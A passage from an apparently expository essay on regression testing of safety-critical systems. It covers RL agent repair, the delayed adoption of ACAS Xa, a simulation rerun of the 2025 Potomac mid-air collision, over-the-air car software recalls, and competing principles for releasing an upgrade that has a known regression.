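Like the original DAST search, this procedure steers away from failures that both systems share. An old checkpoint is particularly likely to share failures with its successor, because the two usually have similar training data, objectives and simulators.

In the football experiment, the bots revealed faults in TiZero's passing and shot timing, although they were no stronger than checkpoints from the middle of its training. A different kind of reference can find weaknesses that come from the training. By contrast, the challengers that He and colleagues trained learn only from the tested agent's own episodes, so they can combine its better moves in new ways but have little to learn from in situations where it never did anything useful.

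Besides the old checkpoint, a tester can use a bot, a planner or a policy trained by a different method as a baseline, with a separate list of cases for each. Only the cases on the old checkpoint's list are regressions. The other lists contain failures that another approach avoids, and those failures may have been present for several versions.

### How training uses up the tests

The cases found can also help repair the tested agent. He et al. continued training the agent on the episodes in which the challenger had beaten it. Its average reward rose in all five tasks, by 12 percent in Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot. They then replayed the known failures from the original safety testing, and separately ran a new two-hour search for failures of the repaired agent.

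| Task | Failures before repair | Known failures that remain | Failures in a fresh search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 77.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MountainCar | 167.2 | 0.0 | 37.4 |
| Acrobot | 1,183.6 | 118.2 | 265.0 |
| Hopper | 154.4 | 40.0 | 106.2 |
| Walker2D | 251.8 | 5.6 | 105.0 |

He and colleagues rightly present the fresh search as evidence that the repair made the agents more robust, since it found fewer failures in every task. But the known cases make the repair look much better than it was. Judging by the known cases, the repair removed 98 percent of the failures in Walker2D and 74 percent in Hopper. Judging by the fresh search, it removed 58 percent and 31 percent.

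Training on the known cases explains part of the gap. The repair used episodes from challengers that had learned from the safety-testing records, so the known failures had already influenced the training data. Selection also explains some of it. The known cases are on the list because the old agent failed them, so almost any change to the agent will fix some of them, while the failures it introduces elsewhere are not on the list. Even a team that never trains on its saved cases should expect them to overstate the next version's improvement.

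Developers can limit the damage by splitting the confirmed regressions into training and test sets before repair. They should split by region, because two starting states a few centimeters apart are practically the same test, and putting one in each set would leak test data into training. After the repair, testing on the held-out regions shows whether the fix carries over to regressions outside the training set, and a new search in both directions shows what the repair broke.

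## Upgrades in service and the decision to release

Simulation can only predict how an upgrade will behave, and watching it in use is the obvious way to check the prediction. This is barely possible yet for ACAS Xa. RTCA finished the standard in 2018, but airlines were still flying with TCAS at the start of 2026.

### ACAS Xa, approved but not installed

During development, the ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests, according to Katz and colleagues. Test pilots have to stay safely apart, so these flights could not include encounters like those DAST finds. The team used them to check its simulators against real flying, get pilots' opinions of the alerts, and find performance problems.

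In an operational evaluation, ACAS Xa then flew across the United States for nine months in ordinary traffic. The results led to changes in the logic for traffic alerts and in the tracking algorithms. A trial like this can show whether pilots find the alerts acceptable, but it is far too short to measure the collision rate. Katz and colleagues estimate that jet transports now have about one mid-air collision every 650 million flight hours, and the world's jets fly about 75 million hours a year.

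Approval of ACAS Xa came slowly. The FAA's technical order for the system took effect in February 2020, but Maggard (2023), in *Collision Avoidance Systems*, told a workshop for the FAA that no manufacturer had received or even applied for certification by September 2023. European rules still required TCAS at that time. According to *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report on the 2025 collision over Washington, Boeing and Airbus would not install a system that they could not certify for European airspace. Europe accepted ACAS Xa in March 2025, through Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343.

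In January 2026 the NTSB still found no ACAS Xa system in operation, and no rule required airlines to switch to it. The FAA has accepted no new TCAS II designs since March 2022, but manufacturers may keep producing the existing ones indefinitely, so an airline has to change only when parts run out.

The International Federation of Airworthiness says instead that ACAS Xa is already replacing TCAS II on commercial aircraft as fleets renew their avionics. The NTSB's account is safer to rely on for January 2026, because the NTSB investigated the question for an accident report and gives reasons for the delay. Some aircraft may have received ACAS Xa since then.

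The official claims for ACAS Xa therefore still come from simulation. The NTSB cites FAA studies in which ACAS Xa improved safety by 20 percent and reduced alerts by 65 percent. The 20 percent improvement is about the same as the reduction in NMACs on the Lincoln Laboratory encounter model. The 65 percent reduction in alerts is larger than the 52 percent in the FAA's earlier comparison, possibly because the studies used different encounters or different versions.

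### The Washington collision, run again with other equipment

On January 29, 2025, a regional jet approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with a US Army helicopter over the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The jet carried a collision avoidance system, TCAS II, and the helicopter had none.

TCAS gave the jet's crew a traffic alert about 20 seconds before the collision. Crews learn not to maneuver on a traffic alert alone, and this crew was busy with a low, turning approach at night. TCAS issued no resolution advisory because it is designed to block all such advisories when the aircraft is descending below 900 feet above the ground. The NTSB concluded that the equipment worked as designed but was ineffective.

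Lincoln Laboratory then reran the encounter with other equipment. It took the aircraft's paths either from radar, which updates every 4.7 seconds, or from the NTSB's second-by-second reconstruction, which also draws on flight recorder data. It simulated each type of equipment at least 100 times with different surveillance errors. The simulated pilots ignored traffic alerts and followed every RA, with the same delays as in the DAST experiments. The table gives the estimated risk of an NMAC relative to current TCAS.

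| Equipment | Lowest altitude for RAs on the jet | NMAC risk compared with TCAS today |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS II on the jet | 900 feet | 100% |
| ACAS Xa on the jet | same as TCAS | no RA, as with TCAS |
| TCAS II on the jet | 300 feet | below 35% |
| ACAS Xa on the jet | 300 feet | below 10% |
| TCAS II on the jet, ACAS Xr on the helicopter | same as TCAS | below 50% |

ACAS Xr is the version for helicopters, and its standard is still a draft. The draft version stops giving alerts below 200 feet, so in some runs it gave none.

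With the current settings, both systems fail in this encounter for the same reason. The designers of ACAS Xa kept the altitude limits from TCAS, so a DAST search would have moved away from this encounter. An AST search on ACAS Xa alone could have found it if the simulator included the altitude limits and traffic close to the ground.

The two rows with a 300-foot limit compare the avoidance logic itself, and ACAS Xa does better. But the test repeats one encounter with many draws of sensor error, so it measures how reliably each system handles that geometry, not how often either would do better in others. It is closer to checking a DAST regression with fresh continuations than to replaying a large set of encounters.

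ACAS Xa also gave its traffic alert 8 seconds earlier than TCAS II, according to *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026). The DAST finding that ACAS X tends to alert later concerned RAs, not traffic alerts. The extra 8 seconds might have helped the real crew see the helicopter, but they didn't affect the simulated NMAC risk because the simulated pilots did nothing until they received an RA.

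The history of the altitude limit matters for any release decision. Early TCAS could not tell whether another aircraft was on the ground, so airplanes waiting to take off triggered RAs in airplanes that were landing. Katz and colleagues report that a trial program before deployment led the designers to raise the low-altitude limit on alerts. Newer transponders do transmit whether an aircraft is on the ground, which removes much of the original reason for the higher limit, but nobody adjusted the limits.

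### What a service record leaves out

An FAA program collects the RAs that aircraft broadcast and combines them with surveillance data on nearby traffic. Analysts learned from such monitoring how TCAS reacts to normal airspace procedures, such as an aircraft climbing quickly and then leveling off 1,000 feet below another. The developers of ACAS X used these results to reduce unwanted alerts.

This kind of record is much better at revealing needless alerts than missing ones. The RA record alone could not have included the collision over the Potomac, and it would also miss a regression in which the new system fails to give an alert that the old one would have given.

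If the new system alerted later than the old one would have, the message it left would look ordinary. Suppose ACAS X issues an RA 20 seconds before closest approach and the aircraft pass 300 feet apart. An analyst can't tell from the message that TCAS would have alerted 8 seconds earlier and kept them 900 feet apart. To find out, the analyst has to run TCAS on the recorded tracks. This works well until either system first issues an RA, because neither has influenced the flight before then. After that, the analyst has to simulate how a pilot would have responded to the system that wasn't on board.

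The Washington reconstruction was unusually good in this respect because TCAS never issued an RA, so the jet's crew had none to respond to. The recorded paths therefore show what would have happened without any avoidance system, and any of the alternatives can start from them.

Collisions are also too rare for a comparison of rates. Suppose ACAS Xa reduces collisions by a fifth. If TCAS has had 180 collisions and ACAS Xa 144 in the same number of flight hours, the difference is 36, with a standard error of √(180 + 144) = 18. A difference of two standard errors is about the smallest that would persuade anyone. At one collision in 650 million hours, 180 collisions take 117 billion hours, or about 1,560 years of today's jet traffic for each system. NMACs are at least ten times as common as collisions, so counting those instead would take up to about 160 years. Even with enough data, a comparison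 of rates would give only the difference between improvements and regressions.

Close passes provide more data. The NTSB reviewed records of airplanes and helicopters on two helicopter routes near the Washington airport from January 2018 to February 2025. It counted 4,067 encounters with a separation of 1,000 feet or less, including 348 with 500 feet or less. Running TCAS and ACAS Xa on each encounter would give about 4,000 paired results from real traffic. Some of the pilots will already have turned away from the other aircraft, so the recorded encounters look easier than they were.

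### Updates to cars already on the road

Car makers can change software on thousands of vehicles in a day, and occasionally an update fails so visibly that it is obviously worse than the old version.

In October 2021, Tesla sent version 10.3 of its Full Self-Driving beta to a group of owners who were testing the software. Some cars then gave false collision warnings or braked without cause. In its recall report to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Tesla attributed this to a communication fault between the two chips of the car's computer. The recall covered 11,704 vehicles. Tesla moved cars back to the previous version within about a day and released a corrected version soon afterwards. It reported no crashes or injuries.

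In October 2025, some Jeep Wrangler 4xe hybrids lost drive power on the road after an over-the-air update. The maker, Stellantis, withdrew the update and sent out a fix.

Tesla's owners could recognize a regression because the fault occurred often enough for many drivers to encounter it within hours, and anyone could tell that a car shouldn't brake on an empty road. They could also compare the two versions, since the same cars had driven the same streets on the old software the day before, and the problem went away when Tesla restored that software.

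Rare failures have none of these advantages. If a car with new software hits a pedestrian in the rain, there is no record of the same encounter with the old version. The manufacturer can replay the car's sensor record through the old software to see whether it would have braked sooner. The replay is valid only up to the point where the old software would have driven differently, a limit that also applies to recorded aircraft tracks. But outsiders seldom have the sensor record or the old software.

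Recalls are also poor evidence of how often updates make things worse, because they include only the faults that somebody noticed and traced to the software. US recall law concerns defects that create an unreasonable risk to safety, and an update can have such a defect even if it reduces the total number of crashes.

### Three positions on a known regression

People who set safety rules disagree about what should happen when a team finds a regression before release but the new system is safer on average.

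One position is that lower total risk is enough. French railways have long used the principle *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good", which also appears in the European railway standard EN 50126. It requires a new transport system to be no riskier overall than an equivalent existing one. Designers can therefore accept more risk in one part of the system in return for less in another. Otherwise, they could hardly replace anything, since a new signaling system or train always fails in some ways that the old one did not.

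For automated vehicles, the corresponding idea is a positive risk balance. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving wrote in 2017 that automated driving is justifiable only if it promises less harm than human driving, and that if the balance is positive, technically unavoidable residual risks are no reason to keep the vehicles off the road. In the terms used for collision avoidance, both principles require improvements to outweigh regressions, measured by harm. If they do, a list of the individual regressions does not affect the decision.

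Critics of this position argue that each new failure must be fixed or justified individually, because the people who gain are often not the people who lose. Philip Koopman, an automated vehicle safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) that a positive risk balance is necessary but not sufficient. He objects, among other things, to transferring risk onto vulnerable road users.

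Suppose that 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians die each year in some city, and that after a software upgrade the numbers are 50 and 30. Total deaths have fallen from 100 to 80, so the balance is positive. But pedestrians now face 50 percent more risk, though they didn't buy the software and benefit from it only when they travel by car. The German commission had a related concern, and its rules say that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who have no part in creating them. That rule, however, concerns what a car does in an unavoidable accident, not how a regulator counts deaths over a year.

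Lee and colleagues take a third position in their DAST work, asking how likely the regression is and how a repair would affect common encounters. A regression is a reason to examine the design, but leaving it in may turn out to be right. They do not need a rule about who bears the risk, because they treat all encounters as draws from the same airspace.

This last position requires the most evidence in practice. A tester can show lower total risk by replay alone and list regressions by search alone. To weigh a regression, the tester needs the search to find it, an estimate of how often it occurs, and a rerun of ordinary traffic with the repair in place. Lee and colleagues did only the search, so they did not complete the procedure their own position requires.

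### Late alerts as a test case

The three positions separate most clearly over the encounters in which ACAS X alerts too late for two aircraft converging fast in altitude.

Alerting earlier would mean more needless alerts in ordinary traffic, and evidence from air traffic control suggests how much that can matter. The NTSB cites a 2007 study of 607 alerts from the controllers' own conflict alert system, in which controllers did not respond to 44 percent of those near airports. It also gives an estimate that 81 to 87 percent of conflict alerts are needless. In the half hour before the Washington collision, the alert was sounding in the background of 18 of the controller's transmissions. When it sounded for the jet and the helicopter, he took about 6 seconds to respond, partly because he was finishing an exchange with another helicopter. The NTSB warns that high rates of needless alerts can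 dull the response to critical ones. Pilots may react differently from controllers, but needless alerts would probably affect them too.

The effect on pilots need not be large to outweigh the repair. With TCAS 7.1 on both aircraft, Espindle and colleagues found a risk ratio of 1.59 percent when both pilots complied and 9.61 percent when one ignored the RA. Suppose extra alerts made one pilot ignore the RA in one more encounter out of every hundred. The risk ratio would become

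0.99 · 1.59 + 0.01 · 9.61 = 1.67 percent

which is 5 percent higher. If late alerts to fast-converging aircraft cause less than 5 percent of the remaining NMACs, alerting earlier everywhere would then do more harm than good. The figures belong to TCAS, so the threshold for ACAS X may be different.

A narrower option is to penalize waiting when two aircraft are closing at more than, say, 100 feet per second vertically. ACAS X can add penalties to the values from its table during flight, and its designers already use them, for example, to discourage descents near the ground. Few ordinary encounters would meet the new condition, so few would get an extra alert. The team would still have to rerun the large encounter sets, which is how the designers of TCAS 7.1 caught a correction that did harm.

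What each position implies depends on what such a repair does, and on who is in the aircraft.

| Situation | Lower total risk is enough | Fix or justify each new failure | Weigh likelihood against common encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The repair lowers total risk further | release, with or without the repair | repair first | repair first |
| The repair raises total risk, and the failures could happen to any passenger | release | release, with the reason on record | release |
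| The repair raises total risk, and the failures fall mostly on one group | release | hold the release or protect the group in another way | release, unless that group's risk gets extra weight |

In the first row, someone who cares only about total risk may accept a system because it is better than TCAS, even though a still better one is available at little cost. Any rule that compares a new system only with its predecessor has this weakness.

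In the second row, the positions agree on the outcome, and I expect most airline traffic to belong here. Airline passengers don't know in advance which kind of encounter, if any, they will face. The same person benefits from the 20 percent lower risk on one flight and bears the regression on another.

The third row would apply if some type of aircraft regularly climbed or descended at 4,000 feet per minute or more. Its crews and passengers would get late alerts far more often than anyone else, while most of the benefit would go to airliners in level flight. The objection about who bears the risk would then be as strong as it is for pedestrians. A tester can check for this by sorting the confirmed regressions by aircraft type, airport and kind of operation before totaling them.

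The low-altitude limit in TCAS illustrates a practical benefit of written justifications. Blocking RAs near the ground was reasonable when airplanes on the taxiway triggered them. That reason weakened when transponders changed, but the limit stayed. If the designers had recorded the reason and its technical assumption beside the limit, somebody would have had cause to reconsider the limit when the assumption stopped being true.

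### What the published rules require

The rules for collision avoidance come closest to the first position, though they also involve a lot of negotiation. According to Katz and colleagues, the design team reports safety and alerting figures to committees at RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE. There, regulators, manufacturers, airlines, and pilots' and controllers' unions discuss the figures, sometimes along with independent evaluations, and approve the system by consensus. Tuning ACAS X took 15 months of alternating between simulation and adjustment. The measures Katz and colleagues list are the probability of an NMAC, the risk ratio, and the frequency of needless or disruptive alerts, reversals and altitude crossings. Each is an aggregate for one system at a time, and the list does not include the number of regressions.

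The FAA has a rule that mentions late advisories, but it is about faulty equipment, and a unit that runs the ACAS X logic correctly is not faulty when that logic delays an advisory. Maggard explains that the agency defines a "missing RA" as one that doesn't occur, or comes late, when there is a real threat. It classes a missing or incorrect RA as "hazardous" and a false RA as "major", which is one step less severe. Manufacturers must develop the software to a correspondingly strict standard. Because air traffic control and the pilots' own lookout are also available, the FAA allows a somewhat higher probability of failure than usual for that class, but manufacturers may not downgrade the severity.

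The ranking is still informative because it shows how the FAA compares the two errors when each happens once. The late-alerting question is harder because the two errors don't happen equally often. Designers accept a few more cases of the worse error to avoid many more of the milder one.

In February 2026, the NTSB (2026) recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on newly built aircraft that currently must carry TCAS, and require airlines to retrofit existing ones. Neither recommendation includes a condition about encounters that TCAS handles better. The NTSB also wants helicopters in the busiest controlled airspace to carry ACAS Xr once its standard is published. The FAA can decline these recommendations. The Air Current, a trade publication, reports that a bill in Congress, the ALERT Act, would put the ACAS X recommendation partly into effect.

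For the altitude limits, the NTSB chose a two-step approach that resembles the weighing by Lee and colleagues. It asks the FAA to evaluate whether ACAS Xa could issue alerts at lower altitudes, and to require the change on all affected aircraft only if the evaluation finds it safe. The recommendation doesn't specify an acceptable number of extra alerts on ordinary landings.
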